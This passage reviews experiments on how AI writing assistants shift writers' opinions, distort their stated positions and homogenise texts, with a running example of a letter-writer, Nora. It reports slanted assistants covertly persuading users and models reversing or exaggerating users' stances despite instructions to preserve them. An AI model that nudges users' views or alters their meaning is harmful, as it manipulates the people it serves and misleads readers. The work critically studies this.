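4. *An attitude survey after the writing.* The text is not enough, because a writer may let a sentence stand without believing it. Unrelated questions in between make it less likely that she simply repeats what she has just written.
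5. *Checks on awareness.* Researchers ask participants whether the suggestions seemed balanced and what they think the study is about. Someone who has guessed its purpose may give the answer she thinks the researchers want.

Asking people for their opinions both before and after the writing task would show how much each person's opinion changed. But someone who has just stated an opinion may feel committed to it, so the first question has to come long before the task.

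If the control group writes with no assistant, a difference between the groups could come from the slant of the suggestions or from having suggestions at all. Researchers can separate the two by giving the control group a balanced assistant, or by testing two assistants that favour opposite sides. If each assistant shifts writers' opinions toward the side it favours, the mere presence of an assistant can't explain both results.

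### The experiment on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page. 507 people wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it.

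The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model many generations behind current ones. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, it suggested a continuation, which she could accept word by word with the tab key. The model tended to follow the writer's opinion if she argued strongly against the side it was meant to support, so the researchers inserted a new hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. Judges read a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side.

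Participants tended to take the assistant's side, both in their posts and in the later survey. Among people who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society and 33% said it wasn't. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good. The critical assistant moved people in the opposite direction by a similar amount.

Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. A language model produces some opinions more often than others, which makes those opinions easier to express. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which somebody composes a message for an audience, latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it.

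#### How large is the effect?

Jakesch and colleagues report effect sizes of *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the formula Φ(*d*/√2) converts *d* into a probability, where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For *d* = 0.22, a randomly chosen person with the favourable assistant would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half. If the assistant had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

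With groups of about 500, chance can move *d* by a fair amount. The 95% confidence interval for the favourable assistant is, by a rough calculation, 0.10 to 0.34. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable. Their groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and since both groups saw suggestions, the difference must come from the content of those suggestions.

The effect on one person is modest, but it could matter if millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, since a shift of ten percentage points would change the outcome of many votes.

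#### Did people notice?

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions. Writers who finished quickly produced the posts that leaned most toward the assistant's view, but posts by people who took four to six minutes also leaned that way.

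Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed a slant, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Since the suggestions were one-sided, this is good evidence that people overlook bias in an assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues also conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's influence, but the evidence for this is weaker. Between 20% and 34% said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The effect on survey answers was small enough that, by a rough calculation, it could have come from fewer than one participant in five moving one step, for example from "undecided" to "yes". Many of those who denied any influence may therefore have been right. To show that people are influenced without knowing it, researchers would have to find a shift in opinion among those who deny being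 influenced.

#### The missing starting point

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before writing, because they didn't want them to commit to an opinion beforehand. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds, or whether the assistant persuaded opponents or only encouraged people who already partly agreed.

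The groups also differed in their answers about earlier opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation. The groups should have started out alike, so some participants may have remembered their old view as closer to the assistant's than it was. If so, asking Nora whether she has always favoured a toll is an unreliable way to find out where she got the idea.

### The experiments on policy issues

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four members of the 2023 team, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 1,485 and 1,097 participants, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). The new experiments fixed two weaknesses of the earlier design.

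In the first experiment, everyone wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others wrote with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions were about 24 words long and favoured the tests. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing but had no suggestions while writing. The final survey mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

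On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words.

Half a point is hard to compare with *d* = 0.22 without knowing how widely the answers varied. In a 2026 experiment on universal basic income, which also used a five-point scale, 0.49 points equalled 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions on testing varied about as much, the effect was probably around a third of a standard deviation, somewhat larger than the effect in 2023.

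In the second experiment, each participant wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. This time the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of participants who used the assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's did not change. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a change of opinion than the 2023 survey.

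#### Warnings

Before the writing task, the researchers told some participants that the assistant was biased. They told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, in Scientific American, quotes Mor Naaman, a member of the team, as saying "Nothing helped". *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but by Naaman's account it was more specific because it mentioned bias. About three quarters of participants given AI suggestions still called them reasonable and balanced.

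Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people with a mistaken belief about economics discussed it with a chatbot. Telling them first that the chatbot favoured the other political party reduced its persuasive effect by roughly a quarter. This warning presented the chatbot as a political opponent, which may put people on their guard more than a general remark about bias. It is also easier to stay on guard against a chatbot that argues with you than against an assistant that suggests the next few words of your sentence.

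### Why would co-writing change an opinion?

Neither team designed its experiments to find the cause, and Williams-Ceci says so. But the results do fit some explanations better than others.

#### New information

The assistant may simply have given people reasons they hadn't thought of, as some writers report. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then went through a replay of the session with each of them. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), detailed answers from an AI changed people's beliefs more than brief ones did, which also suggests that content matters.

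However, a list of the same arguments worked less well than the assistant, which suggests that information isn't the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because people read the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing when writers were looking for something to say. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of an average session of about four. Participants may therefore have taken in the assistant's arguments more thoroughly than those in the list.

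Jakesch and colleagues also object that arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas the posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence. This is weak evidence because it shows when the text changed, and a writer can accept a slanted opening sentence before she is convinced of it.

#### Deference

Participants may have accepted the assistant's view because it seemed to know more than they did. In the 2023 study, 84% of those who agreed with the assistant said it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed said it wasn't. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the polished sentences showed that a knowledgeable person had researched the subject. That person and one other said that after about four sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted a chatbot's wrong answers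 in much the same way.

But people should defer less when they learn that the source is biased, and the warnings made no difference. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people also moved towards the AI's view more readily on claims they could check than on matters of opinion, and the co-writing experiments were about opinions. Deference may explain why people accept suggestions so easily, but it explains less convincingly why they still agree with those suggestions in a survey after a warning.

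#### Inferring one's view from what one has written

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by observing what they do. A writer who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that she likes it. According to a related theory, cognitive dissonance, writing something she doesn't believe makes her uncomfortable, so she changes her opinion to match what she wrote.

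Both theories explain why co-writing had more effect than reading a list, since only the co-writers had the assistant's arguments in their own text. They also explain why a debriefing failed, because learning that the assistant was biased doesn't change what a writer has already written. Jakesch and colleagues report that people who accepted many suggestions showed the strongest influence. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so this pattern could arise without anyone changing their mind.

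The participants who accepted nothing are a problem for both theories. They had no borrowed sentences to infer an opinion from, yet their answers leaned the same way. They may have differed from the control group from the start, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random but the writers chose whether to use it. Or the suggestions may have influenced the sentences they wrote themselves.

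#### Which reasons come to mind

Bhat and colleagues found signs that suggestions influenced writers' thinking. The more suggestions a writer saw on a topic, such as loneliness or global connections, the more she wrote about it, even excluding the words she had accepted. In interviews, writers said they had started asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another began to think less about the benefits as drawbacks kept appearing in the suggestions.

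One possible explanation is what psychologists call biased scanning. The writer may have known the arguments on both sides, but the assistant kept showing her one side for several minutes, so those arguments came to mind first when she reached the survey. This explains why opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. It also explains why warnings failed, since telling writers that the suggestions are biased does not supply the missing arguments. Biased scanning fits the findings slightly better than the other explanations, though several could be true at once. It does not easily account for writers who react against the assistant. Two of the people interviewed disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a counterargument, which should have brought their own side to mind.

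Researchers could test what causes the shift in opinion by asking half the participants to list the best arguments on both sides just before the survey. If the main cause is biased scanning, in which people think mostly of arguments for the side they are writing for, the shift should be smaller in that half. If people have inferred a new opinion from their own text, the list should make less difference.

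Whether the writer's opinion lasts affects whether the survey measured a belief at all. Guingrich and colleagues count a belief as handed over to an AI system only if it keeps guiding the person later. An opinion that lasts only while one set of arguments is fresh in the writer's mind would not count.

### A different topic and a different kind of text

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested co-writing with a more personal kind of text. Participants described their lives and then wrote a story about themselves in an imagined future, while an AI system suggested continuations. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was set in a future where cuts to specialist training had led to a 14-month wait for an appointment. In the other, with 894 people, it was set in a future where an attack on satellites had disrupted everyday life. One comparison group used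 the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, and another read a story by an expert.

People who co-wrote about science funding supported it only 0.10 standard deviations more than people who co-wrote on an unrelated subject, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For protecting satellites, the difference was 0.67 standard deviations, so a random person who co-wrote about it would be more supportive than a random member of the comparison group about 68% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the survey questions between the experiments.

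Familiarity may explain part of the gap. Co-writing raised support by 0.21 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding and had almost no effect among the rest. Nora had never considered a lorry toll, so this evidence suggests her opinion of it was more open to influence than her opinion of the northern route.

Because one comparison group also wrote with the AI system, these effects don't come merely from using an assistant. But nobody wrote the same story unaided, so imagining a 14-month wait, or life without satellites, might have changed opinions just as much without AI. The expert's stories also differed from the co-written ones. The one about science funding, for example, described a girl whose cancer was cured.

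### Assistants that nobody has told to take sides

In their experiments, Jakesch's and Williams-Ceci's teams told the assistant which side to take. They were testing how a slanted assistant can affect writers' opinions, and their results don't show that ordinary products have that effect.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversations with voters about policy. Models instructed to argue one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with the same models without instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. This is the clearest null result so far for unmodified models, although it concerns conversation rather than co-writing.

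Unmodified models favor one side on some questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six models wrote on 107 political issues in Sweden's 2026 election. When the request took no side, OpenAI's GPT gave mostly neutral or ambivalent responses on 77 of the issues, whereas Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. When the request named a side, all six models nearly always argued for it.

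An assistant will usually help a user express the opinion she states. The risk may then be that she comes to hold that opinion more strongly, which an experiment with an assistant set up to favor one side doesn't test. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that ordinary assistants made writers look more extreme to readers, but did not compare the writers' own opinions before and after using the assistants.

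### From one sitting to everyday use

Participants in the co-writing experiments used the assistant once and answered the survey soon afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and followed its users for much longer. The 3,160 participants first had four weeks to get used to it. Then, for one randomly chosen group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

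Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds on the same subject moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly income of $1,500, those effects correspond to differences of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Even among people who received its arguments, opinions shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

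When Nora asks for help with a letter about a bypass, the bypass is already the subject, so every suggestion is an opportunity to favour one side. We can therefore infer little from the basic income results about slanted co-writing on a topic the user has chosen.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The subject was the same as in 2023 and the effect was similar. This time the control group also had an assistant, but participants chatted with it instead of writing an essay.

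Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10. More than half of the effect seems to have lasted, but both figures are uncertain enough that it may have faded more or less than that. Jakesch and colleagues did not test how long their assistant's effect lasted, and Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift in the newer co-writing experiments lasts for weeks or months.

Repeated use could make the effect grow, or people could get used to an assistant's slant and discount it. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment didn't show the effect growing, but the average user saw the subject mentioned only two or three times in eight weeks, far less often than someone who writes with a slanted assistant every day would.

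Jakesch and colleagues also recruited people who take part in online studies for money, paying them $1.50 for about six minutes, and nobody had to defend the post afterwards. Nora would probably read her letter more carefully, because her neighbours might see it and a councillor might question her about it. But she also chose her assistant and may have trusted it for years, while the participants had used theirs for only a few minutes.

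## How to measure what an assistant changes in a text

Suppose Nora writes in a draft that the northern route "may damage" the allotments, and asks her assistant to improve the paragraph. The assistant changes this to "will destroy". She likes how it reads and sends it to the council. A survey of her opinions would find no change, because she would still say only that there might be some damage. But the council has received a stronger claim than she would make herself.

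To measure what an assistant changes in a text, researchers need something to compare the assisted text with. They can ask readers how they see the writer based on text she wrote alone, find out how people revise without help, or score which side of an issue the text took before the assistant edited it. Each comparison can miss changes that the others detect.

### What readers infer about the writer

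Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political proposals each, from a pool of 100. For each proposal, the writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed her reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT) then wrote another paragraph for her, working from just her rating, her reasons or her own paragraph. She could edit the result until it reflected her opinion.

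Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. These results don't show whether approving a text makes someone its author.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred her own version, since she would be unlikely to send the AI version. With AI, writers appeared 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Their writing seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought they were more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. All three models had similar effects.

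The impression changed more when the writer gave the model less to work from. The average change across 20 scales was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating, 6.0 when it had to "improve" a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one.

When an assistant changes readers' impressions of a writer, it may make them more or less accurate. If Nora expresses herself badly, an assistant might bring readers closer to what she really thinks. Röttger and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. The AI versions made the impressions less accurate.

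This method suits questions about how a text affects readers, because it measures their reactions directly. But it can't show which words caused those reactions, or whether the claims changed at all. Readers who found a paragraph clear also tended to find its writer confident and extreme, so some of the 4.5 points may come from readers taking fluent prose as a sign of strong conviction, even where the argument is the same.

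#### What writers minded, and what helped

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes. Most were happy for AI to make their writing clearer (81 out of 100 on average), more informative or more relevant. They generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their political opinions, emotions or background. Making their opinions look more extreme scored only 35, even though they had approved paragraphs that did this.

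Perhaps the writers didn't know about the effects of AI. A second study, with 669 writers, required some of them to acknowledge a notice about these effects before editing and again before choosing a version. Some notices warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI paragraphs. Warnings had also failed in the co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

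In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the assistant instead. The models worked only from lists of reasons, which had produced the largest effect on extremity in the first study. Without intervention, writers looked 7.4 points more extreme. When the researchers added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's position, the effect fell to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

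Reranking worked better. The model produced several paragraphs, and a second model, trained on the ratings from the first study, predicted how extreme readers would find each one. A third model predicted how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem, based on her reasons. The system chose the AI paragraph whose score was closest to that prediction, penalizing paragraphs more for making her look more extreme than for making her look more moderate. This cut the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But it also reduced the gains in clarity and apparent confidence, and writers preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking.

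#### Whether the impressions matter

In a fourth study, 802 readers played a game with real money. For each paragraph, they had 20p and could give any part of it to the author. They believed that the gift would triple and that the author could return some of it, so a larger gift suggested more trust. On average, they gave 1.56p more to authors of AI-assisted paragraphs. In a fifth study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than human ones did.

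Both effects were larger for paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most. Where AI had changed impressions little, its versions were no more persuasive than the human ones. Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion itself produces the extra trust and persuasion. This is plausible, but they selected the two sets by the paragraphs' ratings, so the set with large changes may contain many badly written originals, which almost any competent rewrite would improve.

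### How people revise without help

Comparing an assistant's revision with the first draft can overstate the assistant's influence, because the writer might have made some of the same changes herself. Nora, for example, might have changed "may damage" to "will destroy" when she reread her draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models' revisions with the writers' own revisions.

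The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. They gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with requests that ranged from general revision to grammar correction.

The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the lists for a draft and its revision is a rough measure of how much the meaning changed. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved further, mostly in the same direction, and ended up in a region that contained none of the students' essays. When making general revisions,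 the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while students changed the frequency of most kinds of word by less than 5%.

A small edit can change a writer's argument. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When Claude Haiku revised the text for grammar, it reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The revised sentence still concludes that America isn't ready, but the reason it gives now counts against that conclusion.

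#### Were the light edits really light?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change the meaning of a text even when people ask for minimal or grammatical edits. The prompts in their appendix weaken this conclusion. For the request they describe as "minimal", they told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is not really a request for minimal edits.

In the main analysis, the grammar request came with the expert's comments, which also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that changed the argument may have been following those comments. When the researchers left them out, the changes were about a third as large. For GPT-5 mini, for example, the distance fell from 0.042 to 0.013. Someone who pastes in a finished text and asks only for grammar corrections should expect much less change than in the main analysis, but still has reason to read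 the result, because the average distance can be small even if an occasional edit reverses a claim.

#### How far is too far?

Embeddings can be used to measure the distance between two texts, but not to determine how large that distance must be before the meaning has changed. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) used one of the same embedding programs as Abdulhai and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is the closest match, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the style and left the content alone.

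The disagreement comes largely from the choice of comparison. Almost any rewrite of a story about a break-up will be closer to the original than a story about a holiday. Comparing the rewrite with a careful human revision is a much stricter test, and a better one for a writer who wants to know what the assistant changed in her text.

Van Nuenen's own word counts also suggest that style and content are hard to separate. The rewrites contained fewer connecting words such as "because", more abstract nouns such as "realization", and more phrases in which the narrator looks back on events. If Nora had written that she opposes the route *because* it would cut through the allotments, an edit that dropped the "because" could keep both facts but lose her argument.

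Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, report that people tend to group related changes into self-contained edits that keep the meaning, while models often scatter their changes and alter the meaning noticeably. Embeddings of whole texts don't capture this difference. The researchers trained a model to suggest changes sentence by sentence, so that a writer can accept or reject each one.

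#### The essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model according to their own reports and chat logs, and the other 27 as heavy users.

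An AI judge sorted the essays by the side they took. The share that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so heavy use may not be what made the essays neutral. People with no strong view about money may have let the model write, while people with something to say wrote it themselves. In that case, the heavy users' essays would have been more neutral than average anyway. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't, or assign people at random to heavy and light use.

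The same problem affects the more reassuring result that light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote without AI, because light users may have been confident writers to begin with. Heavy users described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group described theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

#### Reviews of the same paper

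In the third part of their research, on professional writing, Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review that a detection program classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews were more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the results and whether the method would work on a larger scale. The human reviews more often discussed clarity and relevance.

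According to the abstract, the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in the paper are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out that reviewers who used AI got better papers. But they may have had different priorities to begin with, and nobody knows what they would have written without AI.

### Which side the text takes

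Stance scoring assigns a number to a text's position on a disputed question before and after an assistant edits it. Because a program does the scoring, researchers can test thousands of texts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used this method on nine models. They asked the models to turn short arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts, and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning.

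On their scale, 0 means "against" and 1 means "in favour". For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of posts that people had already labelled as being on each side. A new post scores closer to 1 the more its embedding resembles the average for the side in favour. The final score combines five such programs, which together put about 87% of the human posts and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side.

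The models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. In their own summary of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that support rose for causes such as gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and fell for others such as atheism and the death penalty. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way.

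The main analysis includes only posts that stayed on the same side, on the assumption that users would notice if their posts had changed sides. Such reversals were common on some topics. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna improved posts against feminism, the program classified 18.8% of them as in favour. Only 0.9% of posts in favour changed to against. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B, 60.8% of posts against feminism changed sides.

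Some reversals happened because the model took a joke literally. One person mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice was cracking in summer, and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The improved version was a serious warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a call for climate action.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that asking models for their opinions is only a moderately good way to detect the slant of their edits. The opinions that models expressed directly had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of their edits. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements when asked but shifted users' posts against it.

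#### What a stance score leaves out

The score is the program's confidence about which side a post is on, not how strongly the writer feels. A sarcastic post in favour of feminism scored 0.70, and a cheerful, explicit version scored 0.97. The second is easier to classify, but its writer may not support feminism any more strongly.

Clearer wording can't easily explain the whole result, though. It should move favourable posts towards 1 and unfavourable posts towards 0, and with similar numbers of each, the two effects should roughly cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead found a shift to one side. The program may still be scoring the polite, upbeat tone of AI prose as support. When the researchers repeated the test with instructions that gave a model conservative or liberal views, the scores moved as expected, so the method does detect real slants. They acknowledge that human judges would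 still be a useful check.

An assistant can also affect how people understand a post without editing it. Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed a feature on X that asks the Grok model to explain a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the writer's side more often when the post was anti-abortion. The researchers traced most of this imbalance to a line in X's instructions that encouraged Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed that line, they could no longer detect a clear slant.

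### How a small slant could spread

A post that moves from 0.50 to 0.53 has hardly changed. But if other people read it, take it for the writer's real view and adjust their own opinions, their next drafts will express slightly different opinions, and the assistant will edit those too. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this process mathematically, building on a standard model of social influence by Friedkin and Johnsen.

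In each round, everyone forms a new opinion from two ingredients, the opinion they started with and the posts they read:

*new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average position of the posts*

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly people hold their starting opinions. The posts, which the assistant has edited, show other people's current opinions. In the simplest version, the assistant turns a post at position *x* into one at *mx* + *b*.

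Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.3, and the assistant turns *x* into 0.9*x* + 0.08. The first posts appear at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.53. After reading them, everyone's opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. The assistant then edits posts that start from 0.521, and the process repeats.

| Round | What people think | What their edited posts express |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
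| 1 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| In the end | 0.557 | 0.581 |

To find where opinions settle, we look for a value that the next round leaves unchanged:

*x* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.08) = 0.206 + 0.63*x*

So 0.37*x* = 0.206, and *x* is about 0.557. The group has moved by 0.057, nearly twice the 0.03 that the assistant adds to a post in one pass. The posts are still more favourable than the people who publish them.

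The process stops because people keep returning to their starting opinions. If they gave those opinions no weight at all, everyone would drift to 0.8, the one position that this assistant leaves alone (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.8). If they held on to them more firmly, with λ at 0.6, the group would settle at about 0.519 and move less than a single post does. In general, the final shift equals the effect of one pass multiplied by

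(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

when everyone has the same λ and exerts as much influence in total as they receive. In the example this is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the edits they had measured for Gemma 3 12B. With 60% of users relying on the assistant, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of one editing pass. This is the largest figure across many settings, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

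Nobody has observed such a spread on a real platform. The model assumes that readers never discount a post because AI might have polished it, and that no outside news or arguments affect their opinions. It also treats the stance score as an opinion, so an edit that only made a post clearer would count as a stronger view. But it leaves out any effect of co-writing on the writer's own opinion, which in the model changes only when the writer reads other people's posts. If co-writing does shift it, as the experiments on slanted assistants suggest, the total effect could be larger.

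### Texts that grow more alike

If an assistant changes everyone's writing in similar ways, texts by different people may become more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs, which can affect their claims and examples as well as their phrasing. Homogenisation occurs across a group of texts, so Nora couldn't detect it by comparing her own letter before and after. She might notice it if all her neighbours used the same assistant and the council received forty letters that sounded alike.

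Several studies have found homogenisation, meaning that texts become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays either alone or with one of two models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, were more alike in wording and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites research on 880,000 texts, in which the core content stayed the same but the writing became more uniform and less complex.

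Van Nuenen found this convergence in 13 features of style, which all three models pushed in the same direction on average. Their rewrites had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and more varied vocabulary, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32%. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

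AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike to readers on 22 of the 29 characteristics that Röttger and colleagues asked them to judge. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unsure gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Part of this gap may be a statistical effect, because unusually low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the overall spread in apparent confidence also narrowed, from 24.1 points to 20.5.

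Access to an assistant doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some of 211 students to use AI while they studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Essays by students with access were no more alike than essays by students without it. About 70% of the students with access used AI, most often to have concepts explained, and only 29% asked it to draft text. Unlike the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, this comparison includes everyone who had access, however they used it. But students on the same topic had the same introductory reading, so their essays may have been fairly similar even without AI.

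### Where the measurements agree and clash

All three kinds of measurement suggest that an assistant can change a text in ways its writer didn't ask for, and that different companies' models tend to make similar changes. Readers' ratings and stance scores also indicate that telling an assistant to preserve the writer's position is not enough to preserve it. But the findings about stance seem to conflict.

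| Study | What the model worked from | What happened to the stance |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, reasons or paragraph on a political proposal | Looked more extreme to readers |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, trial | Whatever participants typed about money and happiness | Heavy users' essays were more often neutral |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A finished argument or post on a disputed topic | Moved towards one side, depending on the topic |

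The first two results may differ because people gave the model different information. Röttger's writers always told it which side they were on. In the trial, someone could just paste in the question and ask for an essay, and a model that doesn't know the user's opinion often presents both sides. This explanation would fit the Swedish study of political issues, in which GPT was mostly neutral until the request named a side. It would also mean the same assistant could make Nora sound too certain about the northern route and too undecided about the toll.

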